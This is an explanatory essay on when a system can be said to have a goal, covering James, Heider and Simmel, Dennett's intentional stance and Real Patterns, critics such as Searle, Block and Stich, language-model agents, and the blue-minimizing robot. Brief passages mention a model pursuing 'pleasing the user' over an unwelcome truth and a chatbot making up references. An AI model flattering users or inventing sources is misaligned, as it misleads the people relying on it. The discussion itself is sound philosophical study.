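# Attributing Goals to Behaving Systems: The Intentional Stance and Whether Reflexes Can Add Up to a Goal

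## What it means to say that a system has a goal

To attribute a goal to a system is to explain or predict its behavior by naming an outcome it pursues. People routinely do this with one another ("she is trying to catch the train"), and they also do it with animals, thermostats and chess programs. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and AI researchers have all used it as a method. They disagree about when such a description is true and when it is merely useful, and about whether a system must represent a goal internally to have one.

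In *The Principles of Psychology* (1918; first published in 1890), the psychologist William James compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings on a table fly to a nearby magnet and stick to it. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card for ever and never travel round its edge. Romeo, with nothing in his way, moves towards Juliet in as straight a line as the filings, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds some other way. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which lodge under an upturned jar of water, and a frog, which explores until it finds the rim and escapes. He described what Romeo and the frog have in common as "the fixed end, the varying means".

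This is the classical behavioural mark of a goal, and it is still used. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026), a framework for describing goals in biology, takes its definition of intelligence from James and applies it to groups of cells.

Reaching the same end from different starting conditions is only half of what marks a system as having a goal. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* calls this property equifinality. A marble in a bowl has it, because the marble ends at the bottom wherever it is released. But a marble that comes to rest in a dent halfway down will not climb out in order to get lower. That missing ability is central to Watson's (2023) account of goals in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, in which a goal-directed system can move away from its goal for a while to end up nearer to it.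 Watson treats this as a matter of degree. A ball with momentum will roll over a small bump and may settle lower than a ball without it, because its speed reflects the slope it has already rolled down. The ball's goal-directedness is therefore barely above zero, while a system with detailed knowledge of the terrain has more, because it can make long detours through places that look much worse.

James also described a case that is harder to classify than the filings or Romeo. Physiologists removed a frog's head and put acid on its right knee, and the right foot wiped the acid off. When they amputated that foot, the stump moved about uselessly, and in many frogs the left foot then wiped off the acid. Two of James's contemporaries, Pflüger and Lewes, inferred a purpose in the spinal cord. They argued that a mere mechanism would not switch feet, just as a trigger that fires the right barrel of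 a shotgun does not fire the left one when the right is empty. James reported the argument without endorsing it, and he noted that the wiping movements are nearly as regular as those of a jumping-jack. One substitute movement is weak evidence of a purpose because a machine with a single built-in backup would also produce it, whereas Romeo is not limited to a single alternative route.

James also held that an intelligent agent's idea of an end it has not yet reached helps determine what it does. This is a claim about what happens inside the agent, and Romeo's detour does not show that it is true.

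### Why the impression of purpose is weak evidence

People usually attribute purpose to a system just from watching it move, without testing how it responds to an obstacle. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed that even moving geometric shapes can give this impression. They placed two cardboard triangles, a disc, and a rectangle with a door-like flap on a glass plate, then photographed them frame by frame, moving them slightly between exposures, to make a film of about two and a half minutes. They showed it to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. Thirty-three described living beings, mostly people, and 19 told a connected story, commonly one of two men fighting over a woman. The remaining student described the film in geometric terms but called the large triangle "he" near the end.

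Heider and Simmel ran the film backwards for another 44 students, and 42 of them again described human actions. That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the questionnaire asked what kind of person each shape was. Viewers credit a collision to whichever shape moves first, so when the film is reversed, a blow by the large triangle becomes a blow by the small one. Nearly everyone who saw the film forwards said that the large triangle chased the other two shapes round the house. Of the nine who clearly assigned the initiative in the reversed scene, four said the pair chased the large triangle and five said the large triangle led the pair, including one who said it wanted to show them a house it was renting out. Students who saw the same frames attributed incompatible goals to the shapes, which had no goals, since human hands had moved them. Heider and Simmel had staged a fight in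 the forward version, but nobody had scripted the reversed one.

Psychologists have since worked out which movements produce the effect. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review, lists starting to move without a push, changing speed, and changing direction, particularly to avoid a barrier. Avoiding a barrier is also James's mark, and an animator can easily draw it. But the film shows only one path around one wall, and the mark depends on what the shape would do if the wall were somewhere else.

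The impression that something has a goal can be wrong in both directions. *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* describes work by Gao and colleagues, who found that darts pointing at a dot seem to interact with it even when they move at random. The explanation is disputed, and *Perceived displacement explains wolfpack effect* attributes the result to subtle motion towards the dot, added up over many darts. Conversely, *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality* reports that viewers were worst at spotting a chase when the movements were more variable, as they were when a person with an actual purpose, rather than a simple program, steered the pursuer.

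### Reflexes, policies, rewards and utility functions

Several technical terms come close to "goal" without meaning the same thing.

A reflex is a fixed response to a present stimulus, and it does not depend on its effect. In James's example, a cinder gets in the eye, the lids clamp shut and tears flow. Both responses would presumably occur even if shutting the eye drove the cinder deeper.

A policy is a rule that specifies what a system does in every situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write it as π(a | s), the probability that an agent takes action a when in state s. A sheet of paper with an arrow for every square of a maze is a policy, and so is the much shorter rule of a robot that shoots whatever is blue. One can write out either in full without mentioning a goal.

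A routine, or sub-policy, is a reflex-like part of a policy that carries out a familiar sequence of actions, as when someone buttons a coat while thinking about something else. James pointed out that many such sequences start out deliberate and become automatic with practice.

A reward is a score that engineers use to train a system. A program that learns chess might receive one point for every game it wins. The points shape how the program plays during training, but the finished program need not pursue points, or even contain anything that corresponds to them.

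A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, and theorists use it as a formal stand-in for a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a mouse in a maze. An observer might assign 1 to getting the cheese and 0 to everything else. A utility function may exist only in an observer's description of the system, unlike a reward, which engineers apply to the system during training.

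An as-if goal is one that describes a system's behaviour well, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. A plant on a windowsill grows as if it wanted light, and from that description we can correctly predict which way the stem will bend after someone turns the pot.

### When a goal is inside the system

A workable criterion for a represented goal, as opposed to an as-if goal, is that the system has an internal state that carries information about a target and is separable from the rule for acting. Changing that state must also redirect the system's behaviour towards a different target.

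A satellite navigator meets all three conditions. It stores the destination separately from the program that computes routes, so when a driver enters a new address, the same program finds a new route. A handwritten list of turns from a house to the railway station also carries information about the station, since anyone with a map could use the list to work out where the station is. But no single entry specifies the destination, so going to the museum instead requires a new list.

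The requirement that a change redirects behaviour is needed because part of a system can carry information about the target without the system using it to guide behaviour. Suppose the navigator also copies each destination into a log for billing. The log matches the target perfectly, but altering it would not change where the car goes, so correlation with the target is not enough to identify a goal.

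Arghal and colleagues met this problem when they had a language model steer through a small grid to a goal square. They trained probes, small models that read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity, and the probes recovered the goal's approximate position. In preliminary experiments, they then overwrote parts of that activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. Overwriting a single layer, at the positions in the text where the probes had worked, had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers overwrote every layer at once, and then only at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Overwriting every layer is close to giving the model a different grid, so it doesn't isolate a goal. The failure of the smaller edits doesn't prove that there was no goal either, since a network can spread the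 same information over many places.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system can settle such questions. Different systems can realise the same goal in very different ways, so there may be no common signature to look for. They also argue that a goal can lie partly outside the system that has it. For example, a mouse may learn to find cheese while registering only that it is after something yellow. The criterion can handle this case, but doing so takes more experiments. Someone who finds a state that seems to stand for cheese has to test the mouse with white cheese and yellow soap before naming the target.

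### Does it really have a goal?

James offered his mark as a test for mind, which is a broader question than whether a system has a goal. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that crediting AI systems with goals is less controversial than crediting them with beliefs, because people do not usually think a goal requires a mind. Even so, there are three competing answers to what would make it true that a system has a goal.

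The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has a goal if describing it as having one predicts its behavior well. Taking what he calls the intentional stance means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Levin and Resnik hold a similar view in biology, that a goal exists wherever goal-based tools work well for prediction and control.

Jerry Fodor, also a philosopher, held that wanting something means having an internal symbol that represents it and helps cause what one does. On this view, being able to predict a system's behavior by assuming it has a goal is evidence that it has one, but is not the same as its having one. Much of the research that looks for goals in neural networks similarly assumes that a goal corresponds to some distinct internal state.

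Paul Churchland gave the most sceptical answer in 1981, when he argued that beliefs and desires belong to a mistaken folk theory of behaviour, which a mature neuroscience would replace. If he is right, Romeo has no more desire for Juliet than iron filings have for a magnet, and both move only by physical mechanism. William James had earlier mentioned writers with a similar view, who thought that physiological mechanism alone produced even voluntary acts.

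These philosophers could watch the same frog wipe the same knee, agree on every movement, and still give different answers.

### Can parts without goals make a whole that has one?

James described a man entering a railway station as the conductor calls "All aboard!" The man's heart stops for a moment and then pounds, and his legs speed up. He stumbles, and his hands shoot out to break the fall. A cinder gets into his eye, and the lids close. James classed the heart and eyelid movements as reflexes, the hand movement as "semi-reflex", and the running as voluntary. But he insisted that these kinds shade into one another, and that an outside observer might be unable to tell them apart, since every movement suits the situation. Running may therefore involve the same kind of process as blinking, only more of it and better arranged.

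Physiologists cut the frog's spinal cord at different places and found that its segments are independent mechanisms, each governing its own region of the body. No segment, as far as anyone can tell, has the goal of defending the frog, yet the frog defends itself. Besides the question of representation, then, we can ask whether responses that individually have no goal can together make up a system that has one, and whether human goals arise this way.

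Levin and Resnik assume that every agent consists of parts, and that the goals of the whole differ in scale from those of the parts. Watson proposes a way to measure the difference. He starts with what each part tends to do and how far it gets when the parts obstruct one another. If organising them in a certain way lets them all get further, the whole has more agency than its parts. Single cells, for instance, tend to survive and divide, but loose cells do not normally grow into colonies of tens of trillions that last for decades on dry land, as the cells of an animal's body do. The measure presupposes that each part already tends towards something, if only as a ball tends downhill, and Watson concedes that this moves the problem of defining a goal from the whole to the parts. The measure can show that a whole does better than its parts by their own standard, but not that a collection of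 reflexes has acquired a goal in Fodor's sense, which would require some state within the collection to stand for the target. For Dennett, the parts hardly matter as long as predictions about the whole come true.

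## A thermostat and a chess computer: Dennett's intentional stance

If a system has a goal whenever describing it as having one predicts its behaviour, then which systems have goals depends on what counts as a good prediction. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three ways of predicting what a system will do, which he called stances. To see how they differ, suppose a chess computer's opponent, playing Black, captures its knight on f3 with the queen, overlooking a white pawn on g2 that can take the queen. What will the computer play?

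To answer from the physical stance, one finds out what the machine is made of and what state it is in, then applies the laws of physics. A physicist would measure the charge on every transistor, calculate how the charges change over time, and eventually predict that the screen will show a white pawn on f3. Nobody could do this in practice, though it should work in principle.

Someone taking the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that the machine does what its designers built it to do. With a copy of the chess computer's program, they could work out its move on paper by listing the legal moves, trying the possible replies to each, scoring the resulting positions by counting pieces (nine points for a queen, three for a knight), and picking the move with the best score. They would get the same answer as the computer, though it might take years. The design stance is quick with simpler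 devices. Most people can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

Someone taking the intentional stance treats the machine as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are. A queen is worth much more than a knight, and nothing on the board makes the capture dangerous, so they predict that the computer will take the queen. A casual player can make this prediction in a second or two without knowing anything about computers.

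These shortcuts can lead to wrong predictions. If a programmer has mistakenly given the queen a value of minus nine, anyone who works through the program will find that the computer will leave the queen alone, while someone using the intentional stance will predict the wrong move. If the power supply is about to fail, only the physical stance will reveal it. The intentional stance also rarely picks out a single move. Dennett estimated that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position make any sense, and the stance predicts only that the computer will play one of them.

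### Working out what a system believes and wants

In Dennett's intentional strategy, one decides to treat a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires if those beliefs are true. He remarked that the strategy helps people design better traps. For instance, a farmer might reason that a fox that has visited the yard most nights ought to know where the hens are and that a dog sleeps by the north gate. It ought to want to eat and to avoid the dog. The farmer would then expect a rational fox with those beliefs and desires to come in from the south, and would put the trap there.

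Much here depends on the word "ought", and Dennett gave rules for applying it. The rule for beliefs is to credit the system with believing every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The fox could have counted the planks in the henhouse, but the number makes no difference to it, so the farmer does not credit it with a belief about planks. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. Suppose the farmer brings the dog indoors and plays a recording of barking at the north gate. The fox will wrongly believe that the dog is there because it rightly believes that barking is coming from the gate and that barking usually comes from dogs.

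Dennett started with a short list of desires to attribute, including survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and added whatever the system believes to be a means to these. Very specific desires generally require language. We could hardly attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy to a creature that could not put that desire into words.

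Beliefs and desires predict behaviour only in combination. A fox that walks past the henhouse may not be hungry, or may not know that the hens are inside. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) quotes an early passage in which Dennett accepted that attributions of belief and desire depend on each other. A single action therefore cannot establish what a system wants, but a long record of actions can, because any explanation of one night's behaviour in terms of the fox's beliefs must also fit its behaviour on other nights.

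### Why a lectern has no beliefs and a thermostat has hardly any

If applied without restraint, the strategy can predict even the behaviour of furniture. While lecturing in Oxford, Dennett suggested that the lectern in front of him believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, as the lectern did.

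Dennett disqualified the lectern because attributing beliefs and desires to it yields no new predictions. Everyone already knew that it would stay where it was, and he had picked the beliefs and desires to fit. But the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and chess computers will do. He therefore reserved the name "intentional system" for systems whose behaviour the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously", and he held that any such system is a believer in the fullest sense.

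A thermostat only just qualifies. Someone who assumes that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees will predict its behaviour correctly on most days. The prediction still holds if someone opens a window, because the boiler runs for longer. It fails if someone holds a lighted match under the sensor, because the boiler switches off while the room gets colder. Assuming instead that the thermostat wants its sensor to be at 20 degrees gives the right prediction in both cases. By the working criterion for a represented goal, the thermostat even contains one, because the position of the dial carries information about the target, is separate from the mechanism that switches the boiler, and redirects the behaviour when changed. A device can evidently meet that criterion and still be a very poor candidate for a mind.

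Dennett says the thermostat's states lack almost any specific connection to temperature. If an engineer connects the same mechanism to a float and a valve, it will regulate the water in a tank, and with other attachments it could control the speed of a train. At most, then, it believes that some quantity is too high or too low and that it should respond in a certain way. That belief is about the boiler in the cellar only because the thermostat is wired to that boiler.

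Dennett then imagined improving the device by giving it an eye to recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone could tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also let it choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and check the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do. It could no longer control a train's speed, because its internal states now fit together in a way that makes sense only for something that heats a building. If its surroundings change, it registers the change and adjusts. Dennett thought that with enough of these connections, only one interpretation of the internal states would remain practical, and we would then say the device has beliefs about heat and about this room.

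Dennett saw no point along the way at which real representation begins. He also held that we first find that the intentional strategy works on a system, and then interpret some of its internal states as representations because of their role in producing the behaviour we predicted. Most people suppose the reverse, that we should look for representations inside a system before crediting it with beliefs.

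### What the Martians would miss

An engineer doesn't need the intentional stance to predict what a thermostat will do. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked Dennett to imagine Martians who could predict people without it too. These Martians are such good physicists that they can calculate the paths of particles and so predict every human movement, and even the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days in advance. If people were believers to each other but only mechanisms to the Martians, having a goal would depend on the limitations of whoever is watching.

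Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. Suppose they predict the exact finger movements and vocal cord vibrations with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. That broker, or a different one, could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. Martians who do not see this do not know which features of the event mattered.

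He also imagined a contest between the Martian and a human to predict what happens next. A woman answers the telephone and says, "You're coming home early? Within the hour? And bringing the boss to dinner?" She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The human overhears this and predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and braking manoeuvre on the way, including one that narrowly prevents a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian because the human did none of these calculations.

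The example works because the human's prediction would have survived many changes to the physical details. If the nearest shop had been closed, the driver would probably have stopped at another. James saw the same flexibility in Romeo, and the Martian can recalculate the particles for each closed shop without ever noticing it. So people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but its success does not depend on their choice. The story does not show that the regularity the Martians miss consists of beliefs and desires, rather than something else that talk of beliefs and desires conveniently tracks. Dennett took up that question ten years later.

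### Patterns in dots and in the Game of Life

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, began with six printed rectangles that shared the same design. Each had ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones and starting with black, which makes five black squares. A program printed the rectangles and added varying amounts of noise, from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. At 1 per cent the squares are obvious, and at 50 per cent nobody can see them.

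Dennett borrowed a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin to say when the squares are really there. One can always transmit a rectangle by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. A series of dots contains a pattern if a shorter description will reproduce it, and is otherwise random. For the cleanest rectangle, the shorter description is "ten black, ten white, repeated, except for the following dots". Identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so the nine exceptions take about 90, and the whole description is much shorter than the full list.

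Listing exceptions one by one stops saving space at about 10 per cent noise, but there are better codes. If the noise flips each dot independently with probability p, information theory gives a minimum of about 900 × H(p) bits for describing the flips, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). That is roughly 73 bits at 1 per cent noise, 422 at 10 per cent, 730 at 25 per cent and the full 900 at 50 per cent, plus a few bits for the rule itself. The pattern therefore fades gradually and is gone at 50 per cent, even though the same program printed the last rectangle. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a test with similar results on real files, in which six increasingly noisy checkerboards of 65 KB each compressed to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

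Dennett's next example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It consists of a grid of cells, each on or off, that updates at every tick of a clock. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and any other cell turns off or stays off. Nothing is hidden, so anyone can predict the whole grid perfectly by applying this rule.

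A glider is an arrangement of five cells that reappears four ticks later, one cell further along a diagonal. Strictly speaking, nothing has moved, since cells only switch on and off. But someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict at once that this one will be ten cells further on after forty ticks if nothing gets in its way. Other arrangements, called eaters, destroy gliders and then repair themselves. One could in principle build a general-purpose computer from such parts. With the machinery for copying itself, it would take about ten trillion cells, and if each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would have to be three kilometres across.

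Such a computer could play chess. Someone who didn't know this would see only a haze of dots on the screen, but someone who did could predict which dots would appear next by working out White's best move, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

On Dennett's view, the example shows that parts without goals can make up a whole that has one. Each cell acts purely by reflex, and nothing in the rule refers to chess, but the prediction that the whole will try to give checkmate comes true. For Dennett, that is enough for the whole to have a goal. This does not imply that collections of reflexes tend to acquire goals. Nearly all arrangements of ten trillion cells do nothing like this, and this one plays chess because an engineer arranged it to run a chess program.

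### How real the patterns are

Dennett called his position "mild realism". On this view, a pattern is real if there is a description of the data more efficient than listing them in full, whether or not anybody has thought of it. Whether a system has a goal is therefore a fact about the world, specifically about a pattern in the system's behaviour. Dennett compared beliefs with centres of gravity, which are not physical parts of the objects that have them.

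Fodor also required a matching pattern of symbols in the brain. Dennett thought some version of this might well be true of people, but he regarded it as a separate hypothesis. To show why, he printed another set of dots. A program scattered black dots most densely around five positions, then repeatedly replaced small groups of dots with the majority colour until sharp-edged bars appeared. The result looked much like the first set, although it had not been made by adding noise to clean bars. Orderly behaviour might similarly come from a brain that contains nothing as orderly.

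Dennett's view implies that two conflicting patterns can be equally real, which many philosophers find hard to accept. He imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman differently. Both predict her well, each dismissing a few failures as noise, yet they sometimes disagree on matters as serious as whether she will kill herself. Dennett held that if neither does better over the long run, there is no further fact about which set of beliefs and desires she really has. A single dramatic success does not settle the question, since the other observer may have been right on other occasions.

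The philosopher Tyler Millhouse proposed a stricter test in *Really Real Patterns* (2021). He argued that a short description is not enough, because making it fit may take a great deal of interpretation. Suppose someone pairs each move of a famous chess game with the state of a boiling kettle at successive seconds. The resulting dictionary translates the kettle's states into brilliant chess, but it has to list them one at a time, since the states that stand for similar moves have nothing in common, and all the chess is in the dictionary. For Millhouse, a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern. The chess computer passes, because the same kind of electrical state always stands for a pawn. The Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse was a researcher, illustrates the danger with the case of a dead salmon that researchers put in a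 brain scanner. They obtained a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives, and meant it as a warning to colleagues about reading too much into data.

Millhouse's test makes it harder to invent goals for a system, but it brings back some of what Dennett left out, because it depends on how the system's states correspond to a model as well as how economically the model predicts. If the model describes internal workings, one program could pass the test while another that makes identical moves fails.

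McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, doubts that any criterion can separate real patterns from spurious ones. One can write any set of data as a pattern plus a remainder in infinitely many ways, and scientists use several of these at once. In measurements of sea level, oceanographers attribute a bulge at the equator to the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys to gravity, and small local differences to tides, winds and currents. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. Dennett would agree that many patterns can be real at once. But an arbitrary pattern usually doesn't shorten the description, because the remainder takes as long to describe as the original data, and a gambler who bet on the pattern would lose money.

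### Four objections

The philosopher John Searle thought that Dennett's view erases the obvious distinction between a person who really is thirsty after not drinking all day and a lawn that is only spoken of as if it had a desire. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle called the lawn's case "as-if intentionality" (intentionality is the philosophers' word for the way a mental state is about something) and denied that it was a kind of intentionality at all. He argued that if a useful description were enough for having a mind, everything would have one, since even water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom.

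Dennett can answer the point about water as he answered the one about the lectern, since saying that a stream is trying to do something doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from its slope. He had less to say about where to draw the line between real and as-if desires, because he thought the attempt was hopeless. He had been more cautious in earlier writing, which *Contextual emergence of intentionality* quotes as saying that his definition "does not say that intentional systems really have beliefs and desires", only that one can predict their behavior by attributing these to them. By 1981 he had dropped this reservation. Searle's objection is strongest for states that people feel, such as thirst. It is weaker for a goal such as winning at chess, because it isn't clear what a feeling would add to the explanation of the moves. One could agree with Searle that the chess computer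 has no mind and still think that it is trying to win.

Ned Block's objection is that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time. Their machine searches this list for a conversation that begins like the one typed so far, then prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as its programmers, and the intentional stance would predict its behavior as well as theirs. Block nevertheless held that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, because it only looks things up.

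The usual reply is that no such machine could exist. Even if there were only a thousand sensible things to say at each of thirty turns, the list would need 10⁹⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. In *True Believers*, Dennett used this kind of rapid growth in possibilities to argue that any real system with versatile behaviour must rely on compact, general principles, which makes good behaviour excellent evidence of suitable machinery. Block could accept all of this, because he claimed that the machinery matters to whether something is intelligent, and an impossible machine can illustrate that equally well.

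Such machines exist on a small scale. Chess programmers have built tables that cover every position with seven or fewer pieces, and a computer that uses them plays these endings perfectly without calculating future moves. We can predict its play as well as by any other method if we assume that it wants to give checkmate. But the table contains only a result for each position, and programmers would have to calculate a new table to make the computer pursue something else. The computer therefore has a goal according to Dennett, but not by the criterion that a goal must be represented. Its makers had checkmate in mind as the goal when they filled in the table by working backwards from checkmate positions.

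Another criticism concerns the assumption that believers are rational. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) praised much of Dennett's theory but complained of its "infatuation with idealized rationality". In his example, a boy who sells lemonade at twelve cents a glass takes a quarter from a customer and hands back eleven cents. Anyone would say that the boy has subtracted wrong. This is awkward to say on Dennett's theory, under which the boy ought to believe that he owes thirteen cents.

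Occasional slips do little harm to a theory that allows for noise, but predictable mistakes are more damaging. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to say which cards one must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4. A psychologist who has seen the results will predict this mistake, while an observer who assumes perfect rationality will predict the right answer.

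Dennett replied that we start by assuming perfect rationality and assume less as circumstances require, and that in cases of real confusion there may be no fact about exactly what a person believes. The first part of this reply leaves open how much less to assume, and in which direction people depart from rationality. Anyone who predicts A and 4 is relying on something they have learned about how people reason, as one relies on knowledge of a program. Stich suggested that we keep attributing beliefs and desires but stop requiring that they fit together rationally. Much of Dennett's theory would survive that change, including his points about the Martians and the patterns.

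Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has raised a difficulty with using the intentional stance to predict behaviour in new situations. People who argue that advanced AI could be dangerous often say that a system will do something it has never done before because it has a goal. But if having a goal just means that the intentional stance predicts the system's behaviour, then the stance's past success is evidence only about similar circumstances. Suppose a chess program has played a million games under the ordinary rules. "It wants to win" and "it wants to checkmate the opponent's king" predict the same moves in all of them. If the rules change so that the player who gives checkmate loses, the two descriptions predict different moves, and the million games give no reason to prefer either.

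A defender of the stance can reply that a goal attribution should also have to predict behaviour in new conditions, and that we should withdraw it if it fails. This requirement is sensible, but it only helps once the new conditions have arrived. To justify a prediction beforehand, we need some reason to think that whatever made the goal a good predictor will still be operating, and that reason has to come from knowing how the system works, how engineers trained it, or how similar systems have behaved. Similarly, Dennett noted that the design stance stops working on an alarm clock full of liquid helium, and we learn where that limit lies from physics, not from watching the clock keep time. Formal measures built on the stance quantify how well a goal predicts behaviour, but they have the same problem.

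### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

Language models have made interpretationism a practical question, because people already predict what a model will do by asking what it wants and knows. In 2024, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald considered the suggestion that a language model is more like a library than a librarian, a technology that passes on what people have written. They thought this could explain much of what models produce, including new sentences, which may get their meaning from human text. They found it harder to explain how a model could coin a name for something new and go on using it, since no earlier writer had used the name for that thing. A speaker with beliefs and intentions could do this easily. Interpretationists can readily accept that a model has beliefs and intentions, because they think even very simple systems can have them without being conscious.

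In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure. They argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether the models have stable enough dispositions to act. They see some evidence of such dispositions in experiments with simple economic games. GPT-3 tended to make more generous offers after first playing the recipient, and GPT-4 accepted smaller shares after first making offers. They are more struck by programming agents, language models that write code, run tests and revise their plans over many steps. It seems natural to say that such an agent believes a certain file contains the bug and wants the tests to pass.

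Against this, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that users set these agents' goals. That seems a weak reason for doubt, since programmers also set the chess computer's goal. They also observe that the agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, although some chatbots now keep notes between conversations. They worry more that small changes in the wording of a request can alter what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means.

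They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, so the one playing chess wants to win even though the one writing poetry has no interest in chess. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) similarly applies the argument of *Real Patterns* to the characters that appear in conversations with a model, and locates their mental states in the exchange between the user and the model. This fits Dennett's theory, but he asked for many testable predictions, and an agent that exists for six lines of dialogue offers few. A programming agent that takes hundreds of steps in one session is a better candidate.

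The other reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies all the varied behaviour. As with the lectern, this attribution predicts nothing if whatever the model writes counts as an attempt to please. It is worth making only if it lets us predict which of two answers the model will give when the true one is unwelcome.

Some of these systems might also qualify on views other than interpretationism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents would have beliefs and desires even on Fodor's theory. On some theories that require a human-like internal organisation, they would not have them. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to become easier for people who look for representations than for interpretationists, because researchers can examine everything inside a model.

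Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that psychologists studying whether people take the intentional stance towards machines have been testing only half of what the stance involves. The most developed questionnaire presents 34 scenarios with a humanoid robot and asks people to choose between a description in mental terms and one without them. But taking the intentional stance also means expecting the robot to act rationally on its beliefs and desires, and people can attribute mental states to a robot without expecting it to act rationally, or the reverse.

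Datteri uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery is low. One observer thinks that the robot wants to recharge and that it believes the charging station is in the kitchen, and so expects it to do the rational thing and go there. Another attributes the same desire and belief to the robot but expects it to follow fixed rules, one of which might make it turn in a circle and stop. Both would choose the mental description on a questionnaire, but only the first would move a bin blocking the charging station. Conversely, an economist can predict a system by assuming that it does whatever best achieves a certain result, without supposing that it has any desires. In this sense, we can say that a thermostat's goal is to keep the temperature within a range.

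Datteri writes about robots, but the distinction applies equally to chatbots. A user may be convinced that a chatbot wants to help with an essay and still check every reference in case the chatbot made one up.

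## A robot that shoots blue objects: whether following a rule amounts to having a goal

A goal attributed to a system can predict its behaviour in familiar conditions but fail to predict it in new ones. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, is a thought experiment about such failures.

His robot has a camera and a laser on a turret. Its entire program is one repeated routine. The robot moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera around and averages the colour values of the pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, it stops, fires the laser at whatever looks blue, and moves on. Someone watching would conclude that the robot's goal is to rid the world of blue objects. They might guess that it is a surgical robot for destroying cancer cells that doctors have dyed blue, or that the Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists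 in blue uniforms.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram five metres in front of it. Destroying the projector would reduce the amount of blue. But every time the robot enters the room, its camera passes over the projector, which isn't blue, and its laser fires through the hologram with no effect. Next, Alexander fits the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things look blue. The robot does nothing to stop him unless he is wearing blue, and afterwards it shoots yellow objects.

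He also imagines that the robot has a side module with human-level intelligence. The module can't read the program and learns about itself only by observing what the robot does, so it too concludes that its goal is to get rid of blue. Teaching it how projectors work doesn't change the robot's behaviour, because the program still controls the laser. Once the lens is on, the module realises that it is shooting yellow objects. It is horrified, and wonders why it can't summon the will to shoot blue ones. It consults several advisers, one of whom says that robots only pretend to care about blue to impress potential allies. Another thinks the module contains two agents, one opposed to blue and one to yellow, which might agree to take alternate days.

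Alexander thought there was something in each of these explanations, but that the mistake came earlier, when someone first called the robot a blue-minimizer. The robot, he wrote, is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". It finds something that looks blue and shoots it, and it isn't minimising anything. (He meant the module as a comment on people, who also read their goals off their own behaviour.)

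Amending the robot's goal can make it fit past behaviour, but the amended goal predicts new cases badly. Suppose the robot wants to minimise whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except for holograms. This covers the lens and the hologram only because whoever wrote it already knew about them. Alexander compared this to overfitting, where someone bends a curve through every data point and gets one that predicts the next point badly. Alexander also pointed out that if the robot really wanted to see less blue, it would shoot its own camera once and then stay still until someone turned it off. A commenter suggested putting a blue-tinted mirror in front of it. Anyone who had read the program could predict that the robot would fire at its reflection, even if the beam bounced back and wrecked the laser while leaving the camera intact.

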